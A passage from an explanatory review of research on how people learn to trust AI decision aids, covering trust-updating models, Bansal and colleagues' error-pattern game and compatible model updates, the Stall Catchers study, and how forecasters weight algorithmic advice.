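The rival models included the Beta-Bernoulli update, the ordinary delta rule, and three in which people answer from a small sample of remembered cases. In another, named after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then revise it in one jump. In the last, people don't learn at all. Strickland and colleagues scored each model on its fit to the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight groups and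 second in the other, because of one unusual participant. The Beta-Bernoulli update did badly because it can't produce a recency effect.

The best-fitting model varied a great deal between individuals. One model clearly fit better than the others for 83% of participants. Depending on the group, the two delta rules together fit best for 26% to 61% of these participants, the "if it ain't broke" model for 9% to 37%, the no-learning model for 7% to 47%, and the Bayesian model for at most 9%. The no-learning model's share was highest in the group whose aid's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%. The two-kernel rule is the best single summary of these groups, but many participants seem not to have followed it.

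*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics (2024)* also reports that people fall into types, some of which don't fit the Bayesian pattern. A decision tree predicted a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy.

### Estimates that do not move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested 240 people on three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on checking grammar, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, in random order. On each trial, they chose whether to use the AI or answer themselves, saw the right answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

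To calculate how far a Bayesian would have moved, the researchers needed to know how firmly each participant held their starting belief about the AI's accuracy. They asked participants beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and expects to move to 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one is treating her belief as if it rested on nine earlier cases. The benchmark therefore came partly from participants' own forecasts of how they would react. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark implied they should.

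Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of a task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and her co-authors count any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since an AI's skill at one task is some evidence of how well its makers built it. In this experiment, though, the carry-over misled people. It also suggests that people form a general impression of an AI even when a change of task clearly marks the boundary between its strengths and weaknesses.

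People move their estimates half as far as they should on average, but the shortfall varies between trials. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials and found that participants did not change their estimates at all after 67.3% of them. Across all the trials that could be analysed, estimates moved 0.49 points for each point the Bayesian update would have moved them. Among the estimates that changed, this slope was 0.95.

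The higher figure leaves out every case in which the estimate stayed put, which alone pushes it up, so it doesn't show that people respond almost perfectly whenever they respond to feedback at all. Suppose a Bayesian would lower her estimate by 10 points after each of four errors. A slower learner privately lowers hers by 5 points each time but reports only multiples of 10, so she moves the slider once her belief has shifted by 10. Her stated estimate falls by 0, 10, 0 and 10 points. The average is 5, which correctly shows her learning at half the Bayesian's rate. If we count only the times she moved the slider, the average is 10, and she seems to match the Bayesian exactly.

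A participant who is bored with the slider may also leave it alone even though her opinion has changed. Biswas and colleagues say their data can't distinguish an unchanged belief from a change that a participant didn't bother to report. The design of the scale may affect how often this happens. In the ship experiments, the slider returned to 50% before every judgement, so participants had to enter a new estimate each time. Strickland and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which the slider stayed at the previous answer, which may have discouraged people from making small changes.

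Participants who never moved the slider in all 30 trials began each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy, on average, and were just as far away at the end. Those who moved it at least once started about as far away and finished 21 points away, so they had corrected less than a third of their error after ten cases with feedback. Questionnaire measures of AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and readiness to trust automation did not predict whose estimates would stay the same during a task, but estimates were more likely to change when the AI's result was far from what the participant expected.

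### Do errors count for more than successes?

Researchers often say that people lose trust in automation quickly and regain it slowly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured these changes in trust over 40 trials. In each trial, their 75 participants picked which of two pictures they had seen earlier, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, answered again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

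| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error lowered trust by roughly three times as much as a success raised it. Yang and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that failures have a stronger effect, but it doesn't show that people are biased against the aid. When an aid is reliable, errors should move an estimate more than successes because they are more surprising. Under the delta rule, someone who thinks an aid is 75% reliable has a prediction error of 0.75 after a mistake and 0.25 after a success, which is also a ratio of three to one.

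To show a bias, researchers need to find a higher learning rate for errors than for successes. The reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues offers some support for this. A model with separate rates for good and bad news best described 26% of the ten-trial sequences, while a model with no change best described 36%, the largest share. But when the researchers simulated data from the two-rate model and fitted all the models to it, they correctly identified the two-rate model only 40% of the time, so these classifications are unreliable.

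In the picture experiment, changes in trust also depended on whether participants' first answers were right and whether they took the advice. When their first answer had been right, wrong advice lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they took it and 3.7 if they ignored it. Correct advice raised trust more when their first answer had been wrong than when it had been right. People who adjust their trust this way are partly tracking how useful the aid has been to them, not just how often it is right.

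Even so, these small adjustments added up to higher trust in the better aids. After the last trial, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability (2026)*, in *Human Factors*, treats sensitivity (whether estimates are higher for better aids) and calibration as separate questions, and examines how both vary with people's exposure to an aid and with how noticeable its errors are. The trust ratings in the picture experiment were sensitive, but they were lower than the aid's reliability in all three groups. A trust rating of 74 doesn't have to mean "right 74% of the time", though. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier findings that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and react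 strongly when they aren't.

### Whether trust recovers

If an AI starts badly and improves, people may not notice. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), participants had an aid to help them judge which of two colours was more common in an image, over 300 trials. Trust fell when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell in a group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, where the aid improved from 70% to 100%, trust rose. When there are only two colours to choose from, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and people who start with one may stop paying attention to it.

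They may also have had too little evidence of the improvement, because participants never learned whether an answer was right and could judge the aid only by comparing its answers with their own impressions. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore ran a version in which 80 people saw the right answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability, whether reliability rose or fell. Participants whose aid began 100% reliable trusted it more throughout than those whose aid began 50% reliable, although the second group's aid was much better by the end.

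This is hard to reconcile with the ship experiments, where people's estimates rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, though slowly. The wording and timing of the questions may explain some of the difference. The ship participants gave a probability after every case, while Holland and Neyedli asked people every ten trials how far they agreed that they could trust the system. A first impression may affect that rating more than it would affect a forecast about the next case.

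*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an earlier version of the experiment, without feedback, that measured behaviour as well as trust. Participants answered before seeing the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Their trust stayed flat whether the aid was improving or getting worse. But when they disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer slightly more often as it improved and slightly less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

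People would switch more often with a better aid even if they had noticed nothing about it, so this result may not reflect learning that the trust ratings did not capture. When the aid is always right, people are wrong whenever they disagree with it, and they tend to feel less sure of their wrong answers. Participants' final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but this would happen to anyone who kept taking the same share of its advice.

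Smaller changes can be hard to detect even with a perfect record of the aid's errors. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids (2026)* analyses when 60 people reported unannounced losses of 5% or 10% in an aid's reliability, within 100 trials. Suppose someone counts every error made by an aid that should be right 90% of the time, and raises the alarm if it makes 13 or more errors in 100 cases. She will miss a fall to 85% about a quarter of the time, and will raise a false alarm about a fifth of the time when nothing has changed.

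### Why the average is not enough

Even someone who overcomes these difficulties and knows exactly how often an AI is right has the same problem as Anna, the doctor who could not tell which of her program's answers to reject.

Two ship-sorting aids could each get 80 of the same 100 ships right but make different kinds of errors. One might make its 20 errors on ships of every kind, with nothing to distinguish them, while the other gets all 20 fishing boats wrong and everything else right. If each aid sees the ships in a different order, so that their errors fall at the same points in the sequence, both produce the same series of right and wrong answers. The Bayesian update, the delta rule and the two-kernel rule use only that series, so each rule gives the same estimate for both aids.

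A person who judges 70% of each kind of ship correctly should still use the two aids differently. She should accept all of the first aid's answers, but when using the second, she should judge the fishing boats herself, as Ben did with scarred lungs.

She can usefully compare the average with her own confidence. If she is 95% sure about a particular ship and knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time, she should trust her own answer. But she would be deciding when to overrule the aid based only on her own confidence, so she would choose the same ships with either aid. She would still accept the second aid's answers about fishing boats whenever she felt less than 80% sure.

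The ship experiments could not have shown whether people do better than this, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features. The person in the two-type example from the previous section would need a separate estimate for each type of ship, which the delta rule can produce. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting estimate of 0.80, one mistake about a fishing boat lowers her estimate for fishing boats to 0.64, below her own 70%, and leaves her estimate for other ships unchanged. With a single overall estimate, the same mistake would make her distrust the aid's next answer about any ship. But to keep separate estimates, she must first suspect that the aid's accuracy depends on whether the ship is a fishing boat, rather than on its size, its speed or the time of day.

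## What makes an error pattern learnable

How easily people find the feature that predicts an AI's errors depends partly on the error pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked which patterns are easiest to learn and tested their ideas with a computer game in which people could earn money only by learning where an AI went wrong.

### Error patterns and decision rules

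An AI's decision rule, h, turns a case x into a recommendation h(x). Its error pattern is a different function. It takes the case and the recommendation together and gives "true" if the recommendation is right and "false" if it is wrong:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}.

Suppose a hospital program's decision rule is to predict that a patient will return within 30 days whenever the patient is over 70 and lives alone. Its error pattern might be that its predictions are wrong for patients with heart failure and right for everyone else. A doctor could read the decision rule in the manual and still not know where it fails, because that also depends on which patients return. Ben, who distrusted his program on scarred lungs, knew its error pattern and didn't need to know how it analyzed scans.

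A person's mental model is her own version of f. In its simplest form, it is a function m(x′) that sorts cases into those where she trusts the AI and those where she doesn't. Here x′ is the set of features she can see, which may not be the ones the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient isn't taking his tablets, which isn't in his records, while the AI may have test results that she hasn't read.

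Bansal and colleagues expected a person's chances of learning f to depend on its parsimony, its stochasticity and the dimensionality of the task. Parsimony is how simply someone can state the pattern. The researchers write each pattern as one or more conjunctions (feature values joined by "and"), with alternatives joined by "or". If an AI errs on young patients with low blood pressure, its pattern has one conjunction. If it also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, the pattern has two and is less parsimonious.

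Stochasticity is how loosely the errors follow the rule. If an AI is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else, its pattern has no noise. If it is right about one in ten of those patients, the pattern is slightly noisy. Noise can come from chance in the outcome itself, or from training, when a simpler model gets some borderline cases wrong. It can also come from information the person lacks. If an AI fails on every scan from one machine but nothing on the scan identifies the machine, the errors will look random to the doctor.

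Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. Every extra feature adds patterns a person might have to consider, even if the AI's errors are unrelated to that feature.

### The assembly-line game

Participants inspected objects on a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. The objects differed in visible features such as size, colour and shape. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The participant could accept the recommendation or override it by pressing a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned the participant nothing.

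| | Marvin right | Marvin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Override | 0 | 0 |

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a companion study with the same game and payoffs, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) set Marvin's initial accuracy at 80% and told participants so. At that accuracy, accepting every recommendation earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as overriding every one, so knowing only Marvin's average accuracy would not help someone earn more. A person who knew exactly where Marvin erred could earn 3.2 cents per object. If the errors were unpredictable, Marvin would have to be right 96% of the time for that person to earn as much.

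The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so nobody could get better at spotting defects. This rules out subject knowledge as a reason for rejecting bad advice, but it also removes the expertise a doctor would bring. Overriding Marvin always gave the right answer, so participants could be perfectly accurate without its help. The game measures how much work they could safely hand over to Marvin, so it can't show whether joint accuracy would exceed what each partner achieves alone.

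Bansal and colleagues hired 25 Mechanical Turk workers per condition and paid them an average of about $20 an hour. They then excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who hadn't taken the task seriously, which left about 19 per condition. Some of those excluded may have tried hard and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably overstate how well a typical person learns. Comparisons between conditions should be less distorted, because the researchers applied the same cut to each.

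### How participants found the pattern

The researchers tracked regret, the difference between the most a participant could have earned in a round and what she actually earned. Average regret was highest in the early rounds and fell as the game went on, so people were gradually learning when to override Marvin. Regret was also higher when Marvin was wrong, because accepting a wrong answer lost four times as much as accepting a right one earned.

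Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, traces one participant's choices over 100 rounds. The objects had three visible features, and the AI advisor, Marvin, was wrong about small circles. After accepting a wrong answer about a small red circle, she began overriding Marvin on small red circles, and for a while on red circles of any size. She then accepted several wrong answers about small blue circles before she learned to override those as well. Later she accepted one more wrong answer about a small red circle. After that, she treated all small circles alike and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

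Her mental model was sometimes too narrow (small red circles) and sometimes too broad in one respect (red circles of any size). A person who settles on the wrong feature early can make both mistakes at once.

In the companion study, the researchers also asked participants when they thought Marvin was wrong, and graded the replies without looking at anyone's score. People who described the pattern correctly had earned the most, those who had it partly right came next, and those who were unsure or wrong had earned the least. It was hard to earn much in this game without acting on something close to the true pattern, although more attentive people might be better both at playing and at describing what they did.

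Error patterns with fewer conjunctions were easier to learn. Participants scored higher over the last 50 rounds when Marvin's errors followed one conjunction of two features, such as "red and square", than when they followed two such conjunctions, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Different participants got different versions of each rule, so the result didn't depend on one colour or shape being easier to notice. Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose from two to seven.

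With the number of visible features held constant, scores rose as the rule named more of them, from two up to six, even though a longer rule is harder to state and so less parsimonious by the researchers' own definition. They attribute the rise to the errors becoming more specific.

### Learning by elimination

Suppose that every object is small or large, red or blue, and a circle or a square. There are three pairs of features, and each pair has four combinations of values, such as small and red, which gives 12 possible rules. Someone who knows that Marvin errs exactly when one of these rules applies can find the right one by elimination.

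| What she sees | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 |
| Marvin is wrong about a small red circle | 3 (small and red, small and circular, red and circular) |
| Marvin is wrong about a small blue circle | 1 (small and circular) |

Marvin's right answers help too. If it had been right about a large red circle, that would have eliminated "red and circular".

If small circles make up a fifth of the objects and half of them are red, seeing Marvin fail on both colours takes 15 rounds on average. A perfect reasoner would need no more rounds than that. The participant who learned about small circles took about three times as long, although she may not have known that the rule involved exactly two features.

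With seven features, there are 84 two-feature rules, and the first error leaves 21 of them, compared with 3 when there are three features. This would barely slow a perfect reasoner, because each further error rules out about half of the irrelevant features still under suspicion. If Marvin errs on a fifth of the objects, errors alone would identify the rule in about 24 rounds on average. Participants with seven features had usually seen enough evidence by the halfway point, yet they still scored worse in the second half, so the difficulty must lie mostly in remembering and combining the evidence.

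One possible explanation is that people start by memorising the particular objects that Marvin gets wrong. When objects have three features, a two-feature rule covers only two kinds of object, so memorising works. When there are seven features, the same rule covers 32 kinds, more than the 20 errors Marvin would make in 100 rounds. A rule that names six of the seven features covers only two kinds. If people learn this way, scores should fall as features are added and rise as the rule names more of them, which is what happened. The participant who treated small red circles and small blue circles as separate problems also seems to have learned this way. But Bansal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and there is another. A longer rule may cover fewer objects, in which case Marvin makes fewer errors and participants can earn more money.

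Elimination also explains why a second conjunction makes a pattern harder to learn. With three features, there are 66 possible pairs of two-feature rules, and an error on a small red circle leaves 30 of them. The next error may come from the other rule in the pair. If Marvin fails on a small red circle and then on a large blue square, someone looking for a single two-feature rule will find none that fits both errors.

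### Noisy patterns

In these experiments, Marvin was wrong whenever the rule applied and right otherwise. Bansal and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others to test the effect of noise. The table lists all four. The last three columns are calculated from the payoffs, and the final one assumes that the rule covers a fifth of the objects.

| Error rate where the rule applies | Error rate elsewhere | Average payoff from accepting where the rule applies | Average payoff from accepting elsewhere | Average wait for a case that contradicts the rule |
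|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Never happens |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | 33 rounds |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | 17 rounds |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | 7 rounds |

When Marvin made no errors outside the rule (a one-sided pattern), participants' decisions improved steadily, approaching 100% correct. When it made errors on both sides of the rule, the share of participants who decided correctly stayed near 50% throughout the game. In the companion study, errors on both sides also lowered scores by far the most, relative to the best possible score in each condition.

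Errors are the most useful evidence, and one-sided noise doesn't make them less informative. If Marvin never errs outside the rule, an error on a small red circle still proves that the rule covers small red circles, which cuts the 12 possible rules to 3. Only right answers become less informative, because Marvin may now be right on an object the rule covers.

When the AI is sometimes right on cases the rule covers and sometimes wrong on cases it doesn't, no single case can eliminate a rule. An error multiplies the odds of a rule that covers the case, relative to one that doesn't, by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. Starting from 12 equally likely rules, an error on a small red circle and another on a small blue circle raise the probability of "small and circular" to 52%, whereas in the noise-free game the same two errors would have identified the rule with certainty.

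Someone who weighs the evidence properly can still learn the rule quickly. For example, the true rule might be "small and circular", and a rival that shares one of its features might be "small and red". If all eight kinds of object are equally common, the two rules disagree on a quarter of them. Once three more of these disagreements have favoured the true rule than the rival, the odds are about 180 to 1 in favour of the true rule. This takes about 17 rounds on average. A perfect reasoner who saw every outcome would have learned a great deal in 100 rounds, so weak evidence alone can't explain why participants hardly improved.

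They may have been treating noisy evidence as if it were conclusive. A person who rejects a rule at the first contradiction will eventually reject the true one, and the last column of the table shows how long this takes. When errors fell on both sides, the first contradiction came after about seven rounds, often before the person would have thought of the true rule. With one-sided noise, it could come much later, and a person who paid attention only to Marvin's errors would never see one.

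The researchers did see signs that participants had difficulty with one-sided noise. When Marvin was wrong about 70% of the objects the rule covered, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the participants accepted its answer. Some participants who overrode a correct answer may have been playing well. Overriding was the better bet for any object the rule covered, because accepting Marvin's answers on those objects lost 10 cents on average.

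### Was it worth learning?

The payoffs may account for part of the failure. If Marvin has a probability p of being right, accepting its answer is worthwhile only if

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8.

With errors on both sides of the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time on objects the rule didn't cover, barely above this threshold. Accepting its advice on those objects earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the noise-free game. If the rule covered a fifth of the objects, a participant who knew it perfectly could expect to make 80 cents over 100 rounds, compared with $3.20 without noise. Overriding every time would earn nothing but avoid the 16-cent losses.

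Partial knowledge was worth even less. In the noise-free game, accepting pays if a person is more than 80% sure that the rule doesn't cover the object. With errors on both sides, she has to be more than 93% sure, because accepting costs 13 cents on average if the rule covers the object and earns only 1 cent if it doesn't. Someone who had partly worked out the pattern would therefore have been right to override almost everywhere, so her choices would have looked the same as if she had learned nothing.

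Overriding may also have kept participants from learning whether Marvin was right. It paid zero either way, and Bansal and colleagues don't say whether the screen then showed the correct answer. If it didn't, participants learned about Marvin only when they accepted its advice. Someone whose rule for overriding was too narrow would soon lose 16 cents and revise it, but someone who overrode on every small object would never find out that Marvin was right about small squares. Errors on both sides would make this problem worse, since a few unlucky losses could persuade people to stop accepting advice altogether.

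An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the same noise, always showing the right answer and cutting the penalty to 4 cents. Accepting the AI's advice would then earn 2.8 cents on average when the rule didn't apply and lose 2.8 cents on average when it did, so even partial knowledge of the rule would raise earnings. If people still didn't improve, the noise would be the likely cause. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors.

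The answer matters because few AI systems are perfect outside their weak spots, so most real error patterns are probably two-sided. But some two-sided patterns may be easier to learn than Marvin's. In the two-type example used earlier, the AI was right on 95% of type A cases and 55% of type B cases. An error multiplies the odds that a case is type B by 9, which makes it stronger evidence than an error in the game. Under the game's payoffs, accepting the AI's advice would earn 3 cents on average for type A cases and lose 5 cents for type B cases, so the pattern would also be more rewarding to learn. The drawback is that a right answer would be weak evidence of a case's type, because the AI is also right on more than half of type B cases.

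Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two equally accurate AI systems pick the one with less noisy errors, and that they sometimes give up a little accuracy to get simpler errors. Low noise and simplicity can conflict, since a simple rule may describe the errors less exactly. They also suggest showing users an on-screen record of the errors so far, which might let them cope with a more complex pattern. This could help a good deal if the main obstacle is memory, as the results with seven features suggest.

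### When an update changes the pattern

Developers can also make what a user has learned out of date by updating the AI. In the example that opens *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a doctor uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor, so she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

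Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game. Participants played 150 rounds, and after the 75th the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule for when Marvin was wrong stayed the same. For another, it became narrower, so that an AI that had been wrong about blue squares was now wrong only about small blue squares. These participants could still trust Marvin in every case where they had learned to. For a third group, the new rule made Marvin wrong about some objects it had previously got right.

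The narrower rule raised participants' scores, but the rule with new errors lowered them below what the researchers estimated that group would have scored with the old, less accurate Marvin. The group's scores later levelled off as people learned the new pattern.

The researchers made that estimate by extending the earlier experiments, assuming that people had stopped improving by round 75. If people would have kept improving, the update did more harm than it seemed to, and the narrower rule helped less.

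The size of the harm also depends on the payoffs. A person who knew both patterns perfectly could earn $2.40 from the old Marvin over 75 rounds and $2.55 from the new one. Accepting a single unexpected error would cost her 16 cents, more than the whole gain. The more accurate AI would eventually make up for such losses, but recovering the $1.60 lost to ten unexpected errors would take 800 rounds. A user who handles thousands of cases between updates might be better off accepting the disruption, especially if her mistakes are penalized less heavily than they were with Marvin.

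To measure how far an update preserves what users know, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. If h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one, then

C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that h₁ gets right.

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. Suppose a doctor's AI sees 1,000 patients. The old version is right about 950 of them and the new one about 980. If all 20 of the new version's errors are about patients the old version got right, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 98%. The score would be this high even if all 20 errors were about elderly patients, because it counts new errors without regard to where the user has learned to trust the AI. A stricter definition, which the researchers call local compatibility, requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. But developers of widely used software can't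 easily find out where each user trusts the AI.

### Training an AI to avoid new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the previous model. For a yes-or-no question, the usual training loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the probability that the new model assigns to yes. The loss is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

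L_c = L + λD, where D = L if the old model was right about the case, and D = 0 otherwise.

The developer sets how much compatibility matters by choosing λ. With λ = 1, the loss on a case doubles if the old model got it right. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, for example, the loss is 0.51 when the old model was wrong and 1.02 when it was right. Training therefore gives more weight to keeping the old model's successes and relatively less to fixing its failures.

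The researchers tried this on records from three fields, predicting whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would fail to repay and whether patients would die in hospital. They trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. Each time, they used either logistic regression (a simple statistical model) or a small neural network. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it didn't.

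Without the extra term, the second model always had a higher AUC, but it also introduced many new errors.

| Model | Task | AUC, old model | AUC, new model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Unpaid loans | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
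| Neural network | Unpaid loans | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for software in use. Few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples, and two versions trained on plenty of data should agree more often. The 40% figure is also suspiciously low. A new model that gets 40% of the old model's successes right can be more accurate overall only if the old model was right on less than about 62% of cases. A higher AUC doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Some of the new errors may come from a different cut-off between yes and no, which developers could adjust without retraining.

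Adding the dissonance term reduced new errors. At first, compatibility rose with little loss of performance, but raising it further made the new model noticeably worse. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, either on every case or only on those the old model got right. Both versions did worse than penalising new errors directly, because the new model copied the old one's inaccurate probabilities.

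The game shows that new errors can hurt people who rely on what they have learned, and the training experiments show that developers can reduce new errors. But no one used these retrained models to make decisions, so the study doesn't test whether they help people decide better. Whether a loan officer would do better with the more compatible model depends on whether she had learned the old model's error pattern, because the new model gives up accuracy to keep that knowledge useful.

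Developers could instead tell users what has changed. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the study, points out that this takes up users' time at every update, and that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in terms people can understand. Developers could also fit the compromise between compatibility and accuracy to the user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) observes that an update can improve an AI overall and still make it worse for individual users, and looks for a better balance through personalisation.

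## Finding the pattern unaided in realistic tasks

Each object in the assembly-line game had only a few features, such as size and colour, so participants could see every feature that might matter. An X-ray has many details, and a radiologist has to work out for herself which of them accompany the program's errors. She can also read X-rays, so she may recognise some errors immediately. Several experiments with images, forecasts and generated content are closer to her situation.

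### Spotting blocked blood vessels

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled. After 20 practice videos, participants judged 40 videos alone. They then judged 40 with an AI's recommendations, seeing the right answer after each, and 40 more with the AI but no feedback. Half the videos at each stage showed a stall.

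The AI was a simulation that got 30 of every 40 videos right. For one group, its ten errors were five missed stalls and five false alarms. For another, it missed nine stalls and raised one false alarm, and for the third, it missed one stall and raised nine false alarms. Two of the three groups therefore had a very simple pattern to find. When the false-alarm AI recommended "flowing", it was right 11 times out of 12, but when it recommended "stalled", it was right 19 times out of 28. Participants could judge how far to trust a recommendation from the recommendation itself, without having to find anything in the video.

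Few participants noticed the pattern in the AI's errors. At the end, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI was making. Most people in every group thought it made equal numbers of errors on stalled and flowing vessels.

| AI's errors in 40 videos | Answered "more on stalled" | Answered "equal" | Answered "more on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 missed stalls, 5 false alarms | 3 | 12 | 4 |
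| 9 missed stalls, 1 false alarm | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 missed stall, 9 false alarms | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 33 people who had a pattern to find and answered the question, 9 identified it and 3 got it backwards. The evidence had been fairly strong, since ten errors would split at least as unevenly as nine to one only about 2% of the time if both kinds were equally likely. But participants would have had to keep a tally while studying the videos, and the answers in the table come from the end of the experiment, after 40 further videos without feedback. By then their rating of the AI's performance had risen from about 2.5 out of 5 after the stage with feedback to 3.3 after the stage without it, although the AI was 75% accurate in both.

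People may act on a pattern they can't describe, but there is little evidence that these participants did. They followed 52% of the wrong advice from the AI that missed stalls and only 32% from the one that raised false alarms, but their own skills explain nearly all of this difference. Working alone, they recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalls, so they could spot a false alarm more easily than a missed stall without knowing anything about the AI.

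The size of this effect can be estimated from the videos participants judged alone. Those who later worked with the false-alarm AI misjudged 23% of flowing vessels and 41% of stalls. That AI was wrong about nine flowing vessels and one stall. At those rates, participants would have misjudged about 2.5 of the ten on their own, and so agreed with 25% of the AI's wrong answers without seeing them. The same calculation gives 42% for the group whose AI missed stalls. Actual agreement was 7 and 10 percentage points higher, respectively, so both groups made some extra errors by following the AI, to a similar extent. The estimates assume that the AI's errors fell on videos of average difficulty.

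Participants also had little reason to learn the pattern. Someone of average skill who knew exactly how the false-alarm AI behaved could have accepted every "flowing" recommendation and judged the other 28 videos herself. She would have got about 29 of the 40 right, one fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation. The AI was least accurate when it recommended "stalled", but she would have been no more accurate on those videos. The experiment therefore shows that people didn't notice a simple pattern, but they might have noticed a more useful one.

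### Giving an algorithm the same weight every time

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the AI's estimate instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studied how people do this when they sometimes have information the algorithm lacks. For example, a shop manager might know that a festival is coming, while the algorithm has only prices and past sales. She ought to be able to predict its errors easily, because it will be wrong when the missing information matters.

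The researchers suspected that people don't reason this way. They expected people to use what they call naïve advice weighting:

final forecast = w × algorithm's forecast + (1 − w) × own forecast,

with the same weight w in every case, whether or not the person has useful private information.

An invented example shows the loss of accuracy. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is perfect except that it ignores festivals, which add 40 sales. The manager knows about the festival effect but underestimates ordinary demand by 10. She gives her own forecast and the algorithm's equal weight.

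| | True demand | Algorithm | Manager alone | Equal weights | Algorithm plus festival effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 100 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Festival week | 140 | 100 | 130 | 115 | 140 |

Her forecast is too close to the algorithm's in the festival week and too far from it in the ordinary week. Raising w would improve her ordinary forecasts but make the festival forecast worse. In general, let P be the effect of her private information and E her error in judging everything else. A constant weight moves her forecast away from the algorithm's by (1 − w)(P + E), but the right adjustment is P.

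In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tested feature transparency, telling people what information the algorithm uses even if nobody can explain how it uses it. This reduced error by 25%. A manager who learns that the algorithm has no data on local events can work out where it will fail without a description of its behaviour.

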